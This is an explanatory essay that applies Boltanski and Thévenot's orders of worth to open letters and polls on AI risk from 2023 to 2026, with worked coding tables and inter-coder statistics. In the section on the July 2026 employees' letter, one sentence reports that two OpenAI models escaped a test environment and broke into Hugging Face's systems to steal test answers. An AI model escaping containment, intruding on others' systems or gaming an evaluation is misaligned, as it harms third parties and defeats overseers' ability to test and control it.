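# How people justify their positions in public disputes over AI risk, and how compromises between their standards are made

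## The theory of how people justify themselves in a dispute

People who argue in public about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) appeal to different standards, and often neither side accepts the other's. The Associated Press reported that in October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and that the three accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the complaint was about how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job.

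Loyalty, professional duty and the general interest all come up in that exchange, though this sorting is an interpretation, not a published finding. OpenAI would still have to answer the charge about safety even if it proved a breach of confidence. Proof that the researchers had done their job well would not show that they had been loyal to their employer.

In France in the 1980s, the sociologist Luc Boltanski and the economist Laurent Thévenot developed a theory of how people justify themselves in disputes, which scholars usually call the "economies of worth". *On Justification* (2006; French original 1991) sets it out at length, and *The Sociology of Critical Capacity* (1999) gives a shorter account. In the theory, people appeal to shared standards for judging who or what counts for more in a situation, such as price, efficiency or the general interest. Boltanski and Thévenot call each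 of these standards an order of worth.

The theory grew out of a quarrel among sociologists. Boltanski had been a close collaborator of Pierre Bourdieu, who explained people's conduct by the dispositions they had acquired over their lives and sought to unmask domination. *Justification, Evaluation and Critique in the Study of Organizations* (Cloutier, Gond and Leca, 2017) describes how Boltanski and Thévenot used games to watch nurses, salespeople and members of other professions sort strangers into categories based on facts about the strangers' work and social milieu. Players from very different backgrounds were able to agree on a common classification, and they explained it by appealing to justice as well as logic. Bourdieu's sociology did little to explain this ability.

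Philosophers at the time were also debating whether people with different views could reach agreement. Jean-François Lyotard held that modern societies contain many local narratives and no common principle that could settle a disagreement between them. Jürgen Habermas held that people who share a language can deliberate their way to agreement. Boltanski and Thévenot took a position between the two. They held that there is more than one standard of justice, but only a few, and that ordinary people know how to use them all.

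### When cooperation breaks down

Boltanski and Thévenot begin with what they call a critical moment, when people who work, campaign or live together realize that something is going wrong and that they cannot carry on as they were. They look back and connect old remarks and half-forgotten acts into a story that makes sense. Then somebody speaks up. The scene that follows can turn violent, but Boltanski and Thévenot set that possibility aside, and critics fault them for it. More often it becomes a dispute, in which people trade criticisms and grievances. Such disputes include rows over the washing-up as well as lawsuits.

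Both the critic and the person criticised in a dispute must give reasons, and some reasons are unacceptable. For example, nobody can reject a colleague's argument because he dislikes her face. Boltanski and Thévenot see no grounds for thinking that these rules differ between the two sides, so they analyse attack and defence with the same tools. The tools must also explain agreement, since people cannot live in a permanent crisis. Their practical test of an acceptable reason is whether the speaker could stand by it no matter who walked in next. The theory does not cover a deal that suits two people but that they could not defend to a newcomer.

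Their example of what justification requires is two drivers after a collision. One has a sick wife, a son with bad grades, a boss who has just humiliated him and a sore throat that he fears is cancer. The other's mother died the day before, his taxes have gone up and a publisher has rejected his book. Each is furious, mostly about things the other did not cause. To avoid a fight, they must set nearly all of this aside as private and turn to what both can recognise as relevant, such as the highway code and the state of the tyres.

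The highway code makes one car collision comparable to others. Boltanski and Thévenot call such a convention a principle of equivalence. It sets the respect in which different people, things and events are alike. People need one before they can argue that someone or something counts for more or has done worse, even in a petty complaint. A writer who protests that he does all the photocopying while his co-author reads in an armchair has already added up his separate chores and weighed them against the reading.

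Objects matter in these disputes as much as words. A dispute may involve a computer whose data somebody has erased, a house that heirs are fighting over or a pile of dirty plates. Boltanski and Thévenot complain that sociologists often treat such objects as mere carriers of symbolic meaning. In their account, people use objects to settle what they are unsure of.

People go through most of life without having to justify themselves. In familiar places, they rely on habits and private cues that an outsider could not read. People who love each other, or who simply work well together, try not to keep track of what they owe each other. Someone who suddenly starts counting, and notices that he has washed the dishes for twenty years and got nothing in return, tends to feel that he finally sees the truth. Boltanski and Thévenot think he feels this because the switch is sudden, and that the state in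 which people calculate is no more real than the state in which they refrain from it.

### The six orders and where they came from

A host who serves the guests at dinner has to serve someone first. Starting with the grandmother or with the host's boss is defensible, but each choice ranks the guests by a different quality. Passing the dishes round the table avoids the choice. Boltanski and Thévenot call what is at stake in such a ranking *grandeur*, which translators render as "worth", "size" or "greatness". They think that disputes in which people justify their positions always come down to a disagreement about *grandeur*.

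To find out which kinds of worth people invoke, Boltanski and Thévenot went back and forth between three bodies of material. One was a set of arguments from disputes in the field, which they collected with a group of graduate students. They give an example from their own profession, in which a colleague publishes a book and somebody praises it because everyone knows it, or because it sells. Somebody else replies that the research is not systematic, or that the book is not creative. Each of these four remarks draws on a different order of worth.

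People seldom spell out their principles in the middle of a quarrel, however, so Boltanski and Thévenot took the classics of political philosophy as their second body of material. The writers of these books had to show systematically that the common good they proposed was well founded. Boltanski and Thévenot read the books as "general grammars of the political bond" and ignored their historical setting. They chose authors who imagine people as fundamentally equal and passed over philosophies of power and force. Their theory does not assume that the parties to a dispute have read authors such as Rousseau, because people encounter the same principles at polling stations, on shop floors, in the media and at family ceremonies.

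The philosophers say little about ordinary objects, so the two authors turned to how-to guides for people working in companies, with at least one for each order. They paired St Augustine with a handbook on creativity for executives, the seventeenth-century bishop Bossuet with a manual of good manners for newly promoted workers, Hobbes with a public relations textbook, and Rousseau with two guides from the CFDT, a French trade union confederation, one of them on how to elect delegates. For the market they found no suitable French guide, so they used a translation of *What They Don't Teach You at Harvard Business School*. They call the exercise "very disrespectful", but its purpose was to show several standards at work in one place, the modern company, to which all the guides apply.

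The table's contents come from Boltanski and Thévenot, except for the saint, the elder and the father, which come from Boltanski's later work with the management scholar Ève Chiapello.

| Order | How worth is judged | What counts as evidence | Who ranks high | Philosopher who supplied the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspired | Grace, nonconformity, creativity | Emotion | Saints, artists, people others find odd | Augustine, *City of God* |
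| Domestic | Esteem, and one's place in a chain of trust | Word of mouth, examples, anecdotes | Fathers, elders, bosses | Bossuet, on politics drawn from Scripture |
| Renown | The number of people who recognise someone | Signs of public esteem, such as trademarks, badges and press releases | Celebrities, opinion leaders, journalists | Hobbes, *Leviathan*, on honour |
| Civic | The collective interest | Formal and official documents | Elected representatives, delegates, federations | Rousseau, *The Social Contract* |
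| Market | Price | Money | Rich buyers and sellers who seize opportunities | Adam Smith, *The Wealth of Nations* |
| Industrial | Productivity and efficiency | Measurements, criteria, statistics | Experts | Saint-Simon |

Efficiency and expertise, which people often list as separate values, are both in the last row. In the industrial order, people judge efficiency, and in a person that quality is professional competence. A machine's measured failure rate and a qualified engineer's opinion of it therefore support the same kind of claim, even when they conflict.

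Some of these standards are easy to confuse. Boltanski and Thévenot distinguish the market order from the economy, because economic life relies on at least two standards, the price a thing fetches and how well it works. Their Harvard guide made the difference clear to them, since its author had grown rich without a factory, by selling the names of famous people to advertisers. Domestic esteem comes from people who know someone's place in a web of dependence, while renown depends on how many people grant recognition. Inspired worth needs nobody's recognition, so an artist who accepts a prize or a large fee has to justify doing so.

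### What every order must satisfy

There are many ways of ranking people that nobody could defend in public. Boltanski and Thévenot find that the defensible ones share two constraints. The first, common humanity, is that all people start with equal standing because they are human. The second, order, is that some people nevertheless rank above others according to a stated principle.

The theory holds that all people share the same basic standing, but also that they can be ranked. To reconcile these claims, it distinguishes a person from the state that person is in. Someone may rank high as an expert today and low tomorrow, when a new method makes the old skill useless, and still have the same basic standing. The theory's constraints rule out permanent ranks. Boltanski and Thévenot give the eugenic city of the French surgeon Alexis Carrel as an example of a construction that fails, because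 a hierarchy of inborn quality leaves the people at the bottom no way to rise.

Boltanski and Chiapello (2002), in *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, describe further requirements for a complete order. It needs a typical test that best reveals who ranks high. People of high rank must also be of use to people of low rank, and must have given something up for their position, so that responsibilities offset rights. Bossuet's king, for example, sacrifices himself for his subjects as a father would, and Rousseau's citizen gives up his particular interests. Without such a sacrifice, a rank would be a mere privilege and could not be defended when challenged.

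These conditions also explain why the orders clash. Each is meant to apply to everyone present in a given situation. A market ranks people by what they can pay, for example, while an election gives each person one vote. When two such orders are applied to the same people, they cannot both decide the outcome, and any further principle proposed to arbitrate between them would be one more ranking to dispute. The orders are in this sense incommensurable, meaning that no higher standard accepted by both sides ranks one above the other. Cloutier and colleagues add that, under this theory, a sociologist has no better claim than anybody else to say which order ought to prevail.

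There are few orders, and a claim can be plainly false within any of them, so the theory does not imply that every justification is acceptable.

Sociologists usually explained the variety of values in a society by its variety of social groups. Boltanski and Thévenot think this makes agreement between groups hard to explain except by force or domination, so they tie the orders to situations instead. Their example is an aeronautical engineer who, in one day, designs a laboratory test of a prototype, discusses sales arguments with commercial managers, lunches with a senator for public relations and takes off his tie for a union meeting. In the evening his wife scolds him for coming home late, and later he hears a gifted young pianist. Each time, he has to recognise which order applies and forget the ones he used an hour before. Susen's *Remarks on the Nature of Justification* (2017) quotes their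 book's claim that others regard people who cannot make such adjustments as psychologically abnormal. To identify a speaker's standard, one therefore has to look at what he appeals to on the occasion, not at his employer or profession.

### Later additions to the list

Boltanski and Thévenot supposed that six orders would cover most ordinary disputes, but said there was nothing special about the number. The orders are historical constructions, and some weaken while others form. In 1999 they wondered whether a "green" worth or one based on communication was taking shape.

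Boltanski and Chiapello made the best-documented addition to the six orders. They compared two sets of French-language management texts, one from 1959 to 1969 and one from 1989 to 1994, each with about fifty texts and 500 pages. The later writers praised flexible, well-connected people who move from project to project, a type that the six orders could not place. Boltanski and Chiapello called the new order project-oriented. In it, people rank high if they are always active and bring others together, and low if they are rigid, rooted or unable to get involved. The typical test is whether they can move from one project to the next. The constraint of mutual benefit applies here too, so to rank high, networkers must share their contacts rather than hoard them for their own advantage, and must leave their teammates more employable.

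Boltanski and Chiapello also used software to count the vocabulary of each order in the two sets of texts, which were of roughly equal size. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, the vocabulary of the project order rose from 1,114 occurrences to 3,996 and moved from fifth place to second. Industrial vocabulary stayed first but fell from 6,764 to 4,972, and civic vocabulary fell from 1,216 to 793. The count is weaker evidence for the new order than it looks, because Boltanski and Chiapello drew up that order from the 1990s texts and could expect to find its words there. It is better evidence of how far managers' language had shifted since the 1960s. They caution that a French case need not hold elsewhere.

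The green order is less settled. In a 1993 article, translated as *An Ecological Justification?* (2017), Claudette Lafaye and Thévenot examined conflicts over the development of nature. They considered whether defenders of nature simply use the existing orders, as when someone argues for a wetland because tourists pay to see it (market) or because it belongs to everyone (civic), or whether a new order was forming with its own principles. A third possibility was that the model itself might have to change to give a river standing, because the constraint of common humanity separates human beings sharply from everything else and a river cannot take part in a dispute about its own worth. Lafaye and Thévenot did not choose between these answers, but Cloutier and colleagues note that many later writers have treated the green order as established.

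### Tests, critique and how disputes end

If someone complains that the best computer in the office has gone to a programmer who is not the best, colleagues can settle the complaint by looking at the programs, the machines and the credentials. Boltanski and Thévenot call this a reality test, or test for short. A test is a procedure, with its objects and measures, that can settle a claim within one order of worth. An examination is a test in the industrial order, a competitive sale is one in the market order, and an election is one in the civic order.

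Boltanski and Chiapello distinguish legitimate tests from tests of strength, but grant that real cases lie on a scale between the two. In a legitimate test, people specify beforehand which kind of strength is being tested and exclude the others. In a test of strength, people may use any kind that works. Profit, for instance, proves merit in the market order only where competition is open, information is transparent and no cartel has fixed the result. Meeting those conditions earns a firm nothing and may cost it a good deal. Strong players therefore have a motive to avoid the established tests and succeed by routes that nobody has yet named or regulated, until critics notice and demand rules for those as well.

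Critique, in this vocabulary, is an objection that appeals to a standard, either to repair a test or to replace it with another. Boltanski and Thévenot give the example of a school examination, which measures pupils' abilities and so is mainly industrial. A critic may point out that one pupil's elegant jacket and distinguished accent reveal his family's wealth, and that the teacher, knowingly or not, has let them affect the mark. This critic accepts the examination but wants to repair it by excluding a kind of worth that doesn't belong in it.

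Suppose that police are beating students at a civil rights demonstration outside while the examination goes on. A teacher tells his colleagues that what matters now is solidarity with the students. No improvement to the examination could satisfy him, because he rejects the industrial standard for this occasion and wants a civic one.

The example also shows why mixed situations invite attack. Pupils, blackboards and timetables are on one side of the window and slogans and policemen are on the other, so a critic can point to whichever set the others are ignoring. Boltanski and Thévenot suspect that this is why organisers of important tests so carefully remove foreign objects from the room. Boltanski and Chiapello think this work can never be finished, because there is no limit to the relationships that might turn out to have influenced a judgment.

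Boltanski and Thévenot drew up a matrix of the criticisms that each of the six orders makes possible against the others. Some pairs of orders produce far more criticisms than others. In France, people often use the civic order to expose a hidden domestic tie, as when the mayor who awards a building contract turns out to be the developer's cousin. People also criticise the civic order from the domestic one, complaining that legal rules destroy warm personal relations.

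Thévenot later doubted that the idea of a test was clear-cut. In *Enlarging Conceptions of Testing Moments and Critical Theory*, he recalls discussing an ambiguity with Boltanski while they were writing the book: some of the occasions they described as tests were ceremonies, arranged so that nobody could object. Boltanski later distinguished "truth tests", which confirm that things are what officials declare them to be, from reality tests, which are open to critique. Thévenot preferred to see two sides of the same engagement. At times people rely on a mark or a measure with their eyes closed, and at other times they open their eyes and notice what they gave up by relying on it. On either account, a procedure may look like a test even if nobody could have failed it.

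A test ends a dispute when both sides accept the order of worth it belongs to. When a critic has attacked the order itself, two tests compete, and the parties can settle the dispute only by returning to one of them or by compromising. In a compromise, the parties draw on two or more orders without settling which one decides. Boltanski and Thévenot give the example of the phrase "workers' rights". Citizens have rights in the civic order, and workers have standing in the industrial order because they produce. The phrase joins the two as if a higher principle covered both, but nobody specifies that principle.

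Compromises are easy to denounce, since anyone can ask which principle decides and get no consistent answer. They last longer when people build them into things and institutions. Boltanski and Thévenot's example is France's Economic and Social Council, which combines civic, industrial and even domestic elements. Cloutier and colleagues cite research on small camembert makers who faced pressure to mass-produce or go under. The outcome was a protected label of origin for cheese made by traditional methods, which shoppers can buy without deciding how to weigh tradition against output.

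Often people drop a dispute without a test or a new agreement. Boltanski and Thévenot find these endings puzzling, and think that understanding them requires looking beyond justice to forgiving and forgetting, where people stop measuring one another. They deny that such silence is always a sign of domination. It can take effort not to see what is going wrong, or to see it and say nothing, and they think ordinary relationships would be impossible if people could not do this.

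## Sorting the appeals made in open letters on AI risk

People who sign an open letter press a complaint in words their opponents can quote, and attach their names to it. Since 2023 researchers, company employees, campaigners and investors have published a string of such texts about AI risk. The writers had time to choose their grounds, so the texts are good places to look for the orders of worth behind a position.

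### A procedure for coding claims

Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio (2016) turned Boltanski and Thévenot's theory into a method of text analysis called Justifications Analysis. They start from a fixed list of categories, the six orders plus ecological worth. They leave out the project order because they consider it a special case that does not quite follow the pattern of the others. The fixed list lets them compare different debates and countries, whereas most similar methods take their categories from the texts at hand, so each study has its own list.

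The unit of analysis is the claim, meaning any public act such as a statement to a reporter, a speech, a report or a demonstration. For each claim, coders record who speaks, to whom, by what means and what they demand. They also record which orders of worth the speaker refers to, and whether each reference is positive or negative, so that criticism of an order isn't counted as support for it. For example, protesters tried to stop the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle because they said free trade would increase inequality. Their claim is coded as positive for civic worth and negative for market worth.

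A claim can be coded for more than one kind of justification. In a sample of Finnish newspaper articles about globalisation from 1999 to 2005, Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio found civic justifications in 82% of claims, market ones in 55% and industrial ones in 18%. The shares for all kinds of justification add up to 170%, so the average claim had 1.7 codes.

People can justify the same demand by appealing to different orders of worth, so the demand alone is not enough to identify the order. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio imagine parents who want to save a day-care centre from closure. The parents could argue that the staff bring out the children's creativity, that the neighbourhood has long respected the head, that a famous paediatrician founded the place, that every child has an equal right to care, or that research favours small units. To identify the order behind a clause in an open letter,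 a coder can ask what good the writers invoke, what proof they offer and whom they treat as entitled to judge.

Two people should then code the same text separately and compare results. Their raw rate of agreement is a poor guide, because two coders who rarely use a code will mostly agree that it is absent. Content analysts therefore correct for chance, often with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

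$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of clauses on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the code. Since a clause can carry several codes, each order needs its own kappa. Suppose two coders go through 40 clauses. Both mark 14 as civic and both leave 16 unmarked, so they agree on 75%. One marks 20 clauses as civic and the other 18, which makes chance agreement 50% and kappa 0.5. Now suppose each finds domestic worth in two clauses, with no overlap. They agree on 36 clauses, or 90%, but kappa is slightly below zero.

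This is a practical worry because the hardest arguments over AI letters concern domestic worth and renown, which appeared in only 2% and 3% of the Finnish claims, respectively.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, linked the letter to a recent security breach in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI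 models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would make a slowdown possible. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The table codes their seven sentences and the signature line. These codes, and those below for the other letters, comments and manifestos, are interpretations, not published findings.

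| What the signatories write | Good invoked | Proof offered | Who has standing | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could bring a much better future, but this is not guaranteed | A better future for all | None | Nobody in particular | None clear |
| Leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research | Technical foresight | The companies' own belief | The companies | Industrial |
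| Capabilities may outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems | Understanding and control | The signatories' judgment | People who must control the systems | Industrial |
| Industry, government and society may need the option to buy time | Security and oversight | None | Industry, government and society | Industrial, civic |
| Competition presses each company and country not to slow down alone | Restraint | None | Nobody in particular | Market (negative) |
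| The world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace | Collective control | The absence of such tools | The world | Industrial, civic |
| The US government should support an international effort to build them | Collective control | Existing work to monitor model releases | The US government and its partners | Civic, industrial |
| Signature line | Competence and recognition | Names, job titles, employers | Employees of frontier developers | Industrial, renown, domestic |

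Coded clause by clause, the letter is mostly industrial, with the industrial code in six of eight rows and the civic code in three. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio would probably treat the whole letter as one claim, since they count a published report or a letter to the editor that way. The letter would then get one industrial plus, one civic plus and one market minus, so the industrial code would no longer outnumber the civic one. Either unit is defensible, but comparisons between letters have to use the same one.

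The sentence about competition is hard to code. Competition between companies belongs to the market order, and it gets a minus because the signatories treat it as the obstacle. Competition between countries doesn't fit any of the six orders well, because states in an arms race are not selling anything to each other.

Several of the letter's phrases are deliberately vague, so people who disagreed about how bad things were could all sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted and endorsed the letter, praised the drafters for writing about "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written about a pause or a shutdown, and for not spelling out the full danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, disliked the vagueness when he went through the text clause by clause. He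 suspected that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean fixing models that break into other companies, while many signatories would take it to mean stopping machines from replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice.

If two coders read "emerging risks" the way Soares's two audiences do, they will code it differently. One will see an engineering problem, which is industrial, and the other a threat to everybody's survival, which is closer to civic. Better training would not remove this disagreement, because the drafters wrote the ambiguity into the text. The word "pace" is like "workers' rights" in Boltanski and Thévenot's account of compromise, a phrase that people with different principles can all endorse. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but said that people would need much more clarity about what pacing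 meant.

Her remark is one of 70 comments in the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, took on the day of publication. The comments contain appeals that the common text leaves out:

- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should decide the pace of progress, which is a civic appeal.
- Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wanted any such scheme to rest on "rigorous, measurable assessments of risk" and warned against arbitrary thresholds. Her appeal is industrial.
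- Toby Scales of Google Cloud did not want capital markets alone to shape the technology, a negative reference to market worth.
- An anonymous Google employee wanted a world in which his or her children could live a full life. That is the nearest thing in these examples to a domestic appeal.

Only about 6% of the signatories commented, so the comments cannot show how common each appeal was among the rest. They do show that people supported the same request by appealing to different orders of worth.

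### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

Nine months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had published a much blunter text. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks). The prohibition would last until scientists widely agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

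A prohibition is a civic instrument because it binds everyone. The first condition is industrial, since scientists would judge whether something works as intended. The second seems civic if "buy-in" means a vote in which citizens decide as equals, but it is closer to renown if "buy-in" means only that most people like the idea.

The signatories have not ranked scientists and the public against each other, because either can keep the ban in place. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio found many such cases in local disputes in Helsinki and Lyon, and called them couplings. In a coupling, a speaker uses two justifications together without changing either or ranking them. Finnish residents especially favored this approach. For example, they defended a tenants' code on the ground that it protected resident democracy and also saved the city money. A coupling is easier to maintain than a compromise because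 each justification is still judged by its own standard.

However, the signatories do not specify who would certify a consensus, how broad it must be, or how to measure buy-in and in which countries. They also set no condition about the benefits that a ban might delay, so a person who thinks delay would lead to deaths has no clause to appeal to.

The 2025 statement requires agreement that development *will* be safe, while the declaration of March 2026 discussed below requires agreement only that it *can* be. Scientists could settle whether development can be safe by showing that a method works. To settle whether it will be safe, they would also have to judge whether the companies would use that method, which is partly a question of trust. A coder who had only the later text would have no reason to add a domestic code.

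The signatories gave a wider range of reasons than the statement did. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, who presented the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, spoke of human rights and dignity. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to companies that make fortunes by serving advertisements. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that the companies were out of step with the public, scientists and religious leaders. The statement included conditions concerning the public and scientists, but none concerning religious leaders.

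### One warning, several codes

Hardin's announcement listed five Nobel laureates among the first signatories, with very different backgrounds. Frank Wilczek won for work on the force that holds quarks together and John Mather for measurements of radiation from the early universe. Daron Acemoğlu is an economist who studies institutions and technology. Beatrice Fihn led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the Peace Prize. Geoffrey Hinton won for work on neural networks, the technology in question, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers.

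Hinton's warning may therefore carry weight as the opinion of a competent specialist (industrial), as the word of a celebrated man (renown) or as the testimony of someone from inside the business (arguably domestic, because listeners must trust a person whose experience they cannot check). One way to distinguish these is to ask what would make people stop listening. Those who would stop on learning that he had never worked on AI were relying on his expertise, while those who would stop on learning that he still held a grudge against his old employer were relying on trust. The objection about never having worked on AI already applies to Wilczek and Mather, so any weight their names carry comes mostly from renown.

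Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio met the same problem with James Tobin, the economist whose idea for a tax on currency trades campaigners revived in the 1990s. They read the proposal as combining market, civic and industrial appeals, then added renown because Tobin was a Nobel laureate known far beyond the left-wing groups promoting his tax. They also described him as a scientific authority. Double coding records both his renown and his scientific authority, which is more honest than making the coder choose between them.

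Job titles are also hard to code. "Chief Scientist, OpenAI" suggests competence, but Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio place arguments from someone's position in an institutional hierarchy under domestic worth. A coder who followed their rule strictly would therefore code the title as domestic, which many readers would not expect.

The form of the evidence and its subject can also belong to different orders. Alex Cloud of Anthropic commented that a year earlier he wrote his own code, and that he now gives high-level instructions to Claude, the company's model, which runs the experiments for him. His subject, productivity, belongs to the industrial order, but his evidence is a personal anecdote, which belongs to the domestic order. Anyone classifying the comment should probably mark both orders and note that no measurement backs the claim.

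### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the texts of 2023

The July 2026 letter attracted signatures by leaving things out, whereas *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published that March, sets out 33 principles under five headings. An unusual coalition signed the declaration, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work.

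The declaration can be read as drawing on all six orders. Its civic principles concern democratic authority over major changes, liberty and legal liability. Its industrial principles call for independent safety standards and for testing chatbots before release, as regulators require for drugs. The clause against monopolies appeals to entrepreneurship, so it defends the market order against firms that would dominate it. The preamble's regret over the replacement of human creators is an inspired theme, and the famous names supply renown.

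The domestic principles are the biggest difference from the employees' letter of July, whose seven sentences contain nothing similar. The signatories want AI kept from supplanting "family, friendship, faith communities, and local connections", and they want children shielded from chatbots that foster emotional attachment. The principle called "AI Loyalty" is better coded as civic, although it sounds domestic, because it concerns the legal duties of doctors, lawyers and therapists.

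The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, supported the "spirit" of these principles and added its own statement, which called work essential to human dignity and asked for stronger bargaining rights and a place for workers in AI research and development. This is another case of the pairing of citizen and producer that Boltanski and Thévenot found in "workers' rights".

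Appealing to several kinds of worth at once may help a campaign. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio argue that Finnish critics of globalisation did best after they stopped simply denouncing markets and began to say that global markets needed democratic rules. That argument combined market, civic and industrial worth, and even a representative of the International Chamber of Commerce came to use it. But this is one debate in one country, and events may have helped the critics as much as their choice of justifications did.

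The texts from 2023 were less careful to avoid dividing people. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter, which more than 30,000 people signed, cited research on the risks (industrial), argued that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions (civic) and described the laboratories as caught in an out-of-control race (market, negative).

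For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. Relatively few feared that AI would soon threaten humanity's existence, though the press had largely read the letter that way. Many were troubled by the speed of competition between companies, and most did not expect a pause to happen. Struckman and Kupiec heard only from early signatories who agreed to answer, so their sample cannot be taken to represent all 30,000. It is enough to show that the orders of worth in a text, which are all that Justifications Analysis records, are a poor guide to the motives of the people who sign it.

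Two months after the pause letter, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. People who disagreed about remedies could therefore sign, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did. The text has few appeals to code. "Global priority" is faintly civic, and the statement contains no proof, so its persuasive force comes almost entirely from its signatures.

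That October, by contrast, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long list of beliefs with no compromise in it. Much of it appeals to inspired worth. He calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone", praises adventure and the hero's journey, and names patron saints. He appeals just as plainly to market worth, arguing that free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy and that prices do what no central planner can. He dismisses credentialed experts, so a coder would mark industrial worth as negative in those passages, although he values productivity and growth, which belong to the same order. He also holds that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", which lets opponents of a pause claim to serve the general interest.

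The appeal to innovation was still in use in July 2026, in milder form. Willison (2026) quoted an open letter from that month defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its signatories placed such models in a "long tradition" of learning from and improving existing technologies, and credited that tradition with driving innovation. Their sentence combines "tradition", a domestic word, with "innovation", which is usually an inspired one.

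### Signatures and polls as evidence

A list of signatures counts the people who recognise a cause, so by itself it is a test of renown. The superintelligence statement is far ahead by that measure, with 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Effort and money can also increase renown. The Future of Life Institute (2026) planned to spend up to $8 million on the Protect What's Human advertising campaign, which ran alongside the Pro-Human declaration.

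The employees' letter had far fewer signatures, but its organisers limited who could sign. Of the 1,134 signatories at launch, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The industrial claim here is that the signatories know the systems, and adding ten thousand members of the public would weaken it. The claim holds better for some signatories than others, since the list includes chief scientists and heads of safety but also a recruiter and account executives.

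The organisers took renown into account, listing the most prominent names at the top and most of the anonymous ones at the bottom. An OpenAI researcher with a large following under the pseudonym roon had signed with his real name, but he said the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

The 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, add neither fame nor competence that readers can check. Readers learn only where they work, and must trust the organisers that this is true. Their anonymity may still be informative, because people who hide their names presumably expect some harm from showing them. In the theory, high rank requires a sacrifice, which suggests that a signature counts for more when the signer sacrifices more. Many of the named signatories probably sacrificed little, since Anthropic's chief executive signed and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. In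 those companies, signing might even have shown loyalty.

The list of signatures is a weak civic test. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These shares do not show what the staff as a whole think, because people who did not sign may disagree with the petition, fear their employer or never have heard of it. An election, by contrast, has a roll of voters and lets them vote no. The signatories also had no mandate, and Stephanie Chan of Google stated that she signed in a personal capacity.

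Signatures also show who else is willing to coordinate, a function that none of the orders describes. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google expected coordination to become possible once people in different companies and countries saw that the others also wanted to slow down. The Future of Life Institute gave the same purpose for its 2025 statement. Someone who would slow down only if rivals did too learns from such a list that rivals are willing, whether or not the signatories are right about the danger.

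Polls seem to fix the civic weakness of open letters, because the pollster chooses the respondents and lets them disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. Given two visions, 80% preferred the one in which humans stay in charge, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 89% preferred humans staying in charge, as did 73% of Trump's. In the same poll, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and 9% disagreed.

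The institute reported a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of 1,004. Weighting the sample to resemble the electorate left it about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. The wording matters more than this loss of precision, because the gap is 70 points. The winning vision combined human control with protection for children, privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and corporate accountability. The losing one combined light rules with letting markets decide what works. A respondent who cared only about children had to choose the same side as one who cared only about monopolies, so we can't tell from the 80% which order moved people.

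When the institute asked about single principles, between 69% and 85% of respondents agreed with each one it reported. This may partly reflect people's tendency, well known to survey researchers, to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. The poll is good evidence that few American voters openly oppose these principles, but it reveals little about which ones they would give up for the sake of another.

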